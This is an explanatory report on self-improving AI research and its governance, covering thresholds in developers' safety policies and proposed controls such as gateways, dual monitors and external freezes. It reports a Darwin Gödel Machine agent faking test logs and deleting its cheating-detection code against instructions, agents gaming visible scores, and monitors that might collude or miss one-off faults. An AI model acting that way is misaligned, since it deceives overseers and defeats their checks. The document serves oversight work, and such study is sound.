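# Guidelines and Shared Infrastructure for Testing Self-Improving AI Responsibly

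## What self-improving AI is and who experiments with it

Self-improving AI is any AI system that changes its own or a successor's code, tools, training or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to improve performance. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would help, but nobody could build one. Parts of self-improvement became ordinary engineering once large language models could write working code, because much of an AI system is code.

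Two related terms cause confusion. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-improvement in which each improved version makes the next improvement. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. An AI system can do automated AI research without improving itself, for example by tuning the training of an unrelated model. It can also improve itself without doing research, for example by tidying its own memory file. Both terms apply when an AI system designs and trains its own successor with no human help. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for that case and says today's systems have not reached it.

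Short of the end point, recursion comes in degrees. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X* is the thing that changes, *Φ* is the feedback, and *I* is the "improver", the part of the system that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. Repeating the step a hundred times with the same *I* counts as repeated improvement. Liu and colleagues call the process recursive only when *I* also changes, because a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. The improver has several parts, and an experimenter can let some of them change while keeping the others fixed.

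### What changes, and who checks

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and how much humans are still involved. Most of the papers (74%) are from 2026.

On the first axis, 393 papers concern systems that improve while in use. Many of these change the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. People or the model itself can edit the scaffold without retraining the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, discussed below, is the standard example. Another 340 papers concern training data and weights. In STaR, an early method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, trains on the rest and repeats the process. In Absolute Zero, the model also writes its own problems instead of using human-written ones, and a code executor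 checks the answers.

In 318 papers, the evaluator improves. The evaluator is whatever decides that one version is better than another, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves agents and their evaluators together, on the reasoning that agents eventually outgrow any fixed test. Another 139 papers are about automating research. Google's AlphaEvolve writes candidate programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It has found faster matrix-multiplication code and better data-centre scheduling, which Google has used in its own AI infrastructure. The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

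The second axis has three steps. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal picks the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly everything in the survey belongs on the middle step, and nearly everything is also what Chen and colleagues call bounded, meaning that the system improves against a fixed outside standard. They think the serious safety risks come from closed loops in which the system also rewrites the standard.

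A-Evolve-Training is the closest published system to a fully closed loop. It ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention, choosing data and recipes, launching runs and deciding what to keep. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. People had still set the objective and the range of options it could choose from.

The counts are approximate because one person did the classification, and they cover only published research. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the counts therefore leave out the most advanced work, which happens inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

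### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Proving that a change to a language-model agent will help is hopeless in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The researchers were from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and the start-up Sakana AI. They began with one deliberately simple coding agent, consisting of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

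1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few children have the best odds, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it shows it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks the best candidates go on to 200.
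5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The program discards the others.

The researchers ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly simple changes. The agents learned to edit a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to use another model call to choose the best attempt.

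Two controls suggest that the loop itself produced some of the gains. When the original agent wrote every modification, progress tapered off early, and without the archive a single bad change made later versions worse. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of tasks and the original scaffold 19.0%. The absolute scores are now dated, since Anthropic reports that models come close to full marks on SWE-bench. The recursion was only partial, because the weights never changed and the agents could not alter the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents.

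The researchers ran everything in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a system under test from affecting anything outside it. They set time and resource limits, restricted network access, and gave the agents no means of altering the host machine. They logged every code change so they could trace a behaviour to the edit that introduced it and undo that edit. They did not use any of the agents on real software. No human approved changes in advance. Benchmark results determined which changes were kept, and people read the log afterwards.

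Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent sometimes faked a log of passing tests it had never run, then later took the log as evidence that its code worked. The problem came from the underlying model, which tended to invent tool results when its input grew very long. The team then had the system try to fix this. The agent's code would attach special markers to every real tool call, and a scoring function would look for signs that the model was imitating one. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had deleted the code that logged the markers, against explicit instructions. This disabled the detection and left the original problem unsolved.

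The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that agents gamed the scores more often when the functions were visible. But the functions relied on markers in the agent's own code, which the agent could change. A selection rule that favours high scorers would also favour this agent as a parent.

### What came after

Most later systems loosen some restriction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its own tools in the middle of a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the original selection rule because the agent with the best score may not have the best descendants. It selects agents based on the performance of their whole lineage.

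In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written routine that agents could not edit turned test logs into an instruction for the next change. Its most direct successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), moved that step into the program the agents edit. *Hyperagents* evolved agents on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for a simulated robot, then transferred them to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds, the transferred agents produced graders with a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for fresh agents under the same procedure. Transferring only the part that writes modifications gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100, so the agents carried over mostly skill at improving.

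The result is somewhat less striking than it first appears, because the starting agent scored zero for failing to produce answers in the required format. Some of the gain therefore came from learning that format. When evolved and fresh agents each ran the full loop for 200 rounds, they finished at 0.640 and 0.610 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, they also did not let agents control the evaluation or the choice of parents, partly for safety, though they have made a preliminary attempt at letting agents control the choice of parents.

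### Who runs these experiments

Universities did much of the published work on scaffolds. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine to KAUST in Saudi Arabia, alongside the Canadian group's work. Cost probably explains some of this. Chen and colleagues point out that studying how a system improves in use takes little more than paid access to someone else's model, while a training loop needs its own processors and frontier-scale automated research needs the computing power of a large laboratory.

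Start-ups are raising large sums to move along that scale. 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese business site, gives an admittedly incomplete count of more than $3 billion invested in the field in half a year. The money went to firms such as Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver was a central developer of AlphaGo, and to several young Chinese companies. Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent have their own projects. No company had yet got a closed loop working. Recursive put about two-thirds of the $650 million it raised into one contract for Amazon's computers (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, wants to sell self-improving AI research to everyone else (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*).

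Frontier developers have the strongest models and publish the least about how they use them. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, and Claude agents there have run an AI safety research project on their own, designing every experiment after humans chose the problem and the scoring. In a post covered by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the automation of its own research in some detail and conceded that it has not worked out a safe way to reach full RSI with systems that still do what people intend.

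The 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is good evidence that these firms are not the only ones doing such work, so a handful of agreements might not cover it. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers, on subjects from clinical reasoning and robot control to a self-repairing agent built for small language models. A few titles concern safety directly, including "Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents". The named organisers came from KAUST, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, New York University, ByteDance, Tencent and Meta, among others, and Tencent and Meta were sponsors. ICLR described the subject as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". Most of the papers probably describe modest, bounded loops, and their number reflects how widely the methods have spread, not how dangerous they are.

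Researchers also move between universities and companies. Jeff Clune was a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper at the University of British Columbia, worked on *Hyperagents* with Meta, and spoke at the workshop under a joint university and DeepMind affiliation.

### Why ordinary testing rules fit badly

Evaluators usually test a fixed version of a system and report on that version. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in two weeks, nearly six a day, and its developers tested each one on coding tasks. If each agent also needed a safety check that took a person a day, those checks would determine how fast the experiment could run. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that such systems could eventually evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

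A corrupted skill in a library that many agents share will also spread, whereas a mistake in a single answer disappears with that answer and developers can roll back a bad weight update, as Chen and colleagues observe. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which safety drifted across successive changes with no attacker involved. Liu and colleagues list the accumulation of errors over iterations among the main obstacles to reliable RSI. Testing each new agent when it is created may not catch these faults. Two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored worse than their own parents, and their value showed only in their descendants. A harmful trait could plausibly stay hidden until later generations in the same way.

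A system that can edit its own program can also edit any safeguards inside it, so one line of work in the survey concludes that controls must run where the agent cannot reach them. That seems plainly right for sandboxes and logs. It is harder to apply to evaluators, because agents eventually learn to game a test that never changes. A-Evolve-Training detected mid-run that its internal metric was reaching record highs while external performance stayed flat, and it revised its search to discount that metric. A complete ban on editable evaluation might have ruled out that correction. A workable rule would have to specify which parts stay locked, and someone would have to be able to verify that they did.

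This leaves open what researchers need to share. Chen and colleagues found almost no technical work on auditable evidence of what a training loop is and is not improving, and academics who might develop it cannot see the most advanced loops. It is also unclear who can enforce rules when versions of the same basic loop run at a university that rents access to models, at a start-up through its contract with Amazon, and inside companies that choose what to disclose.

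## Deciding which experiments need special safeguards

No one proposes the same safeguards for a student's self-editing coding agent and a company whose agents build its next flagship model, but it is hard to decide where to draw the line between them. Rule-makers can base it on the AI (how capable it is and how much it speeds up research) or on the experiment (what the system may change, what hardware it has and who checks the result). Frontier developers have mostly written rules about the AI, and those rules cover only their own models, which leaves out most of the universities and start-ups now running self-improvement loops.

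### Two thresholds from a 2025 workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) records what twenty people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop organised by the Safe AI Forum. Its writers included researchers at Redwood Research in California and at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China. An earlier international statement had called for no AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but it was still unclear what would count as meaningful approval.

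The group's Threshold One is the point at which AI agents automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. A laboratory has reached it when giving up its agents would cost more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. With *P* for productivity, that amounts to

*P*(all staff, no agents) < *P*(half the staff, with agents)

Only software work counts towards the threshold, such as running experiments, building infrastructure and security engineering. A laboratory could therefore pass it while people still chose every research direction. No company will run the test, so Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, how long a human would need for the tasks agents can do, and how useful technical staff find them. These measures are loose proxies. For example, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but that figure does not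 measure how much slower the company would be if its engineers had to write the code themselves.

Threshold Two concerns danger more directly. Agents reach it when they can improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little compute and little human help. The paper defines each term:

- "Quickly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
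- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what developers at the frontier use for training at the time.
- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The compute limit, 100 times a frontier training run, is so high that only the largest companies could come near it. The definition therefore covers agents that would need all of such a company's computing hardware as well as agents that would need only a rented cluster. Agents might improve by rewriting their own algorithms, or through a fixed learning method whose results feed back into it, as when a model trains on data it generated and so gets better at generating data. Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative. They accept that nobody may ever cross Threshold Two, and they offer no metric for it.

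They attach four safeguards, all addressed to frontier developers. The first two are due by Threshold One and the others by Threshold Two.

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even once agents do much of that work. Otherwise an agent with goals nobody intended could falsify a safety experiment or plant bad examples in training data.
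2. They should have tools that detect agents seriously misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. These tools have to work even if the agents try to subvert them.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that come out of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.
4. They should have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software.

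Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so the thresholds are not binding. They work as deadlines for having safeguards ready. Most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that waits until it crosses a threshold will have started too late. A developer that began when the paper came out in April 2025 would finish after April 2027.

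### What frontier developers have written

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

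Doubling the rate of progress is hard because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, assess alignment systematically, and produce risk reports with outside review. Many of the details are in a separate roadmap, which Anthropic describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. The policy also sets out a more demanding standard for the whole industry. For example, a developer would have to argue convincingly that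 even a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. But if it has a clear lead over all other developers, it promises to delay its work until it can make a strong safety case.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, learn of it afterwards. They must approve it in advance only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

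OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set two levels each in their 2025 frameworks. Such definitions change quickly, and Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High requires tighter security. At Critical, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

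Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 defined two levels of AI capability. At the lower level, AI could make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. At the upper level, a model could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. For both levels, the framework mainly called for stronger protection of model weights, and internal Google councils review the response. The emphasis on security fits the danger DeepMind had in mind, which Clymer and colleagues quote as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

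OpenAI's High level probably comes close to Threshold One. If every researcher has an assistant worth one engineer, half the staff with assistants can do roughly as much as the full staff without them. Anthropic's test, which requires replacing everyone, is much harder to meet. The companies' promised responses differ more than their definitions. At the top level, OpenAI promised to stop, DeepMind to secure the weights, and Anthropic to monitor its own development closely and report on it.

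### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

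Anthropic had used the word "expect" in its policy. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Both positions can be right, because a company's research can speed up before any one model can replace its staff. Still, the change was quick. On 1 September, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as low in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, and had described the acceleration as in line with current trends.

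Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close call for some time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by 15 July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models was then low. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the figure was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

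There has been little visible follow-up. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more, but Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Of the planned measures, Anthropic had already launched the security research by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, finished the work on internal testing of safeguards on 6 October. The policy also requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic now says that the company has met the threshold but that its newest model has not, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet.

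### Sorting by the experiment instead

A rule about the experiment would also reach people who did not build the model they use. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from model capability and catastrophic risk without breaking down the improvement loop itself. It proposes five tiers:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
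2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed target needs isolation and saved logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses or changes its own structure needs limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside testing.
4. A system that does most of the research and development needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. For full recursive self-improvement, unsupervised development is off limits in principle, and every experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international evaluation.

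The essay also proposes splitting the loop so that no single system suggests, judges and deploys a change. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent disabled its own cheating detector, which is a good argument for this separation.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is working on the same boundary. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced a project with an $875,000 grant, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. IST says people broadly agree that self-improvement is a risk, but there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely, act together or pause. It expects small gains to build on one another across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than one breakthrough that everyone would recognise.

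The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* sets out plans for risk thresholds, monitoring and escalation procedures, and guidance written with developers. Read literally, the page's definition of recursive self-improvement covers even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which alarmed nobody, so a definition of recursion alone cannot separate routine work from risky work. The project's first article, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be harmless in one set-up and worrying in another.

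### Three invented experiments

The following three experiments are illustrations, not real projects.

**A.** A university group rents access to a commercial model with fixed weights. For two weeks, an agent built on the model rewrites its own scaffold to score better on a coding benchmark. The agent runs in a sandbox, and nobody approves its individual edits.

**B.** A start-up takes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and rents a computing cluster. The model writes training data, trains a successor and tests it, and the successor then does the same.

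**C.** At a frontier developer, agents propose, run and analyse most of the experiments for the company's next model. Staff set the goals and approve the final training run.

| Scheme | A: university scaffold | B: open-weight successor | C: frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Neither threshold, unless the rented model is near Threshold Two | Threshold Two, if the model is capable enough | Threshold One, very probably; perhaps Two |
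| Frontier developers' frameworks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 虎嗅网's five tiers | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |
| Human review of changes | None | None | Some |

Every scheme that uses capability or the share of research done by AI puts C among the cases needing strong safeguards. Sorting by human review alone would rank A above C, which seems clearly wrong. A's agent cannot rewrite the benchmark used to evaluate it, so A lacks the feature that worried Chen and colleagues most.

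The schemes differ most on A and B. The five tiers would require outside testing for A and probably for many of the ICLR workshop papers, which is a heavy burden for work that mostly teaches an agent to edit files better. They would also require the same licence for B as for C, even if B's model were small and barely competent. Clymer and colleagues avoid that mistake by judging agents by what they can do, but they address their safeguards to frontier developers, so nobody in B has to follow them. Their fourth safeguard, preventing theft, could protect a successor to B's model but not the original, whose weights are already public.

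A rule-maker would do best to combine the approaches, asking first what the loop can change and reach, then how capable its strongest model is. On that basis, A needs a sandbox, logs and someone able to stop it, but no licence. The group should have to reclassify the experiment if it moves to a much stronger model, opens network access or lets the agent train weights. B should have an independent test of its starting model and of any markedly better successor. C needs all four of Clymer and colleagues' safeguards, whether or not the company thinks it has crossed a threshold.

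### Vague thresholds, judged by the companies they bind

The main objection to capability thresholds is that nobody can say precisely when a company has crossed one, and the company itself decides. There is good evidence that crossings are hard to identify. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current test requires a judgement about how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, so it is hard to see how anyone could place a threshold precisely.

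Rules about the experiment also have this problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as "most" of the research or as a major change. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In C, it might be one model, a thousand agents, or the company with its staff and computers. Clymer and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a blurred line matters less if developers prepare long before they reach it. That works for logging and security, which a developer can put in place early at some cost, but it helps much less in deciding when to stop.

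Defenders of letting companies judge themselves can point out that Anthropic did declare its own threshold met. It was also under outside scrutiny, since METR had read the private version of its August report and published a disagreement. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's judgment is more credible than Anthropic's own, but the public still has to take it on trust. Under Anthropic's policy, METR's view also does not bind the chief executive.

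The declaration is also weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. News that AI is speeding up the company's research may attract investors as much as it warns them. Anthropic also gave up little by making the declaration, because it did not have to stop anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity about the February rewrite, answers people who wanted firmer commitments by noting that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. That is a fair point about the history, but it concedes that the policy never really bound the company.

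The worse the consequences of crossing a threshold are for a company, the less anyone should rely on that company to report crossing it. If crossing a threshold leads to a halt, an outside judge who can see the unredacted evidence should therefore decide whether the company has crossed it. For lighter duties, rule-makers can avoid much of the argument by basing thresholds on facts that are easier to check. For example, Anthropic's policy already requires its risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and an auditor could check much of that from usage logs.

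## Approving, containing and stopping an experiment

In December 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a way to supervise a company whose AI does its own research. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) call it the first practical and integrated system of its kind, as far as they know. They think a moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it and someone could verify it, and they see no such agreement coming. They also doubt that existing rules can be extended to cover this kind of research. Governance in nuclear power, aviation and finance assumes that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible, and in their view recursive self-improvement undermines all three.

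Nobody has yet put the design into practice. Experiment B from the previous section, in which a start-up has an open-weight model train a chain of successors, is a hard case for it because the start-up has few staff and someone else made the original model.

### Before the run

Under the design, human researchers sort the AI's expected actions into risk tiers before a project begins. Routine actions can go ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the next model's training process or evaluations, need a written case and human sign-off.

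B's research lead would first write a plan, because nobody can sort actions without one. The plan would name the starting model, the parts of the loop that the model may change, the computing budget, the maximum number of generations and the results that would end the experiment early. The lead would attach an independent test of the starting model. Writing training examples in an agreed format and running an agreed test would both count as routine. To change the training code, the start-up would need a written case, ideally with results from a small trial.

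This sorting saves less time in B than it would at a frontier developer, whose agents probably run many ordinary experiments for each one that affects the next model. B consists entirely of training the next model, so its most important steps all fall in the upper tier.

In a firm of ten people, the person who writes the plan could easily be the person who approves it. B therefore needs an approver from outside the project, and the model must have no power over the approval. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) would keep the human veto and the mechanisms that enforce it out of the system's reach. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) would do the same with final approval, permissions and the authority to restore an earlier version, but adds that this boundary still needs testing in use. The model may propose a new safeguard as long as it is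 not the sole approver. This allows useful corrections like the one A-Evolve-Training made.

### During the run

The research model works in a sandbox and can act on the world only through a single gateway, which is digital infrastructure, not an AI model. The gateway carries out only operations that people have approved in advance, records each one, and can halt any of them immediately. Because every action must go through the gateway, the model cannot propose one action and run another, or ignore an order to stop.

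Everything then depends on the gateway working, and some evidence suggests that such gates fail more often than their builders notice. Zhang (2026), in *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, studied a small loop, guarded by fixed checks, in which agents write software and propose changes to the scripts that manage them. Zhang counted ten defects in those checks. The loop's own test harness had found none of them, and an independent second agent had found eight. The study covered one operator's system over 20 days, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, B's start-up should have someone else test its gateway before the run and file the result with the plan.

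*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about AI systems that do science, treats self-improvement as a special case that calls for strict sandboxes, with no web access and no way to acquire more computing power. For B, that means the start-up's staff hold the account with the cluster's owner and the model never sees the credentials. A spending cap enforced by the cluster's owner would add a second limit that the start-up's own software cannot lift.

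After AI agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026, laboratories moved quickly to lock their systems down. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that containment does not work unless laboratories can detect a loss of control, and that their ability to do so has not kept pace.

Ginns and colleagues propose using two monitoring models. The first comes from the same provider as the research model and checks every action before the gateway carries it out. They think only a model of similar capability could check everything, but a model so closely related to the research model may share its blind spots or collude with it. So a second monitor, from a different AI provider, must approve every non-routine action and also checks a sample of the routine ones. It reports to an independent external review panel, not to the developer. The panel reports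 to a government body and can do so without going through the company's board. They also propose a supervisory monitor, internal and external audits, a team for escalated cases and protections for whistleblowers.

How much the second monitor sees depends heavily on the sorting that people did beforehand. If it samples a share *s* of routine actions, and *k* of those actions are faulty, the chance that it sees at least one faulty action is

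1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If 5% of actions are sampled, the chance of catching at least one of 20 faulty actions is 64%, but the chance of catching a single faulty action is only 5%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to find repeated faults, but it will probably miss a one-off. Any action that could do serious damage the first time it happens belongs in the upper tier, where the second monitor checks every action.

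Using a second provider also gives less independence than one might hope. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that using a different verifier does not ensure independence, and models from two companies have plausibly learned from much of the same text. B's first monitor could also be an untouched copy of the starting model, but if the experiment succeeds, each generation will exceed that copy's abilities by a wider margin. The start-up would have to bring in a stronger monitor every few generations, or stop when it could not find one. It could not use a later generation as the monitor, because nobody would yet have grounds to trust it.

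The gateway writes every action to a tamper-evident record (one that shows any later alteration) with no reporting by the model, and a copy goes outside the company. This would have helped with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents tampered with their own evidence. In B, the panel would be the natural holder of the outside copy. If the start-up changes what it logs, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* would have it retest whether the record covers what reviewers need.

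### Stopping and restarting

Any one of the monitoring systems can freeze a run by itself, without waiting for a person. Only a human from the external review panel can lift the freeze, so nobody inside the company can overrule a stop.

This makes an experiment easy to stop and slow to restart, which is appropriate when the experiment is dangerous, but false alarms will cost money. B's start-up pays for its cluster even when it is idle. Waiting for a panel that meets monthly would ruin the start-up, so somebody on the panel would have to be on call. Otherwise the start-up will press for less sensitive monitors, and the safeguard will weaken without a deliberate decision.

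To get a freeze lifted, the start-up should show the panel a record of what led up to it, an explanation of the cause, and proof that the repair covers everything the fault affected, which is the hardest of the three. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that removing an unsafe source may leave the skills, workflows and successors derived from it affected. If B's model wrote a bad batch of training data and a successor has already learned from it, deleting the batch does not fix the successor, and the start-up must go back to the last generation that was not trained on it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires that operators can undo any adopted change in a single step, though this restores only the software and cannot recall an email or a payment.

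*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 to help companies prepare for and respond to incidents during training. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

### Signing off a successor

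The design always requires human sign-off to create or promote a successor, as a brake on the loop. B would need two signatures per generation, one before the training run starts and one before the new model takes over the work. For the first, the approver should see the training data, the recipe and a list of what has changed since the last generation. For the second, the approver needs the history of any freezes and the results of the acceptance test, which a successor must pass before it may replace the version that made it.

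A run without freezes is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang gives a simple model of why. Suppose a certain kind of failure would occur at a rate of *λ* per week, and a safeguard prevents a share *d* of those failures. The probability of seeing no failure in *T* weeks is then

*P*(none) = e^(−(1 − *d*)*λT*)

If a failure would occur once in ten weeks on average, a four-week run has a 67% chance of being clean with a safeguard that prevents no such failures, and a 96% chance with one that prevents 90% of them. An approver who sees a clean month has therefore learned very little about rare failures, which are usually the ones that matter.

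Ginns and colleagues tried their whole structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had already done in real experiments. It stopped three of the five before they took effect. That is a modest result for a test on paper that the designers ran themselves, and it doesn't measure how often the monitors would miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. The structure would probably do best against a single forbidden action, since the gateway blocks anything that nobody approved. Approved work of poor quality is harder to catch. In B, writing training data is routine and a gateway cannot tell good data from bad, so the monitors and the acceptance test have to do that.

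### Whether reviewers understand what they sign

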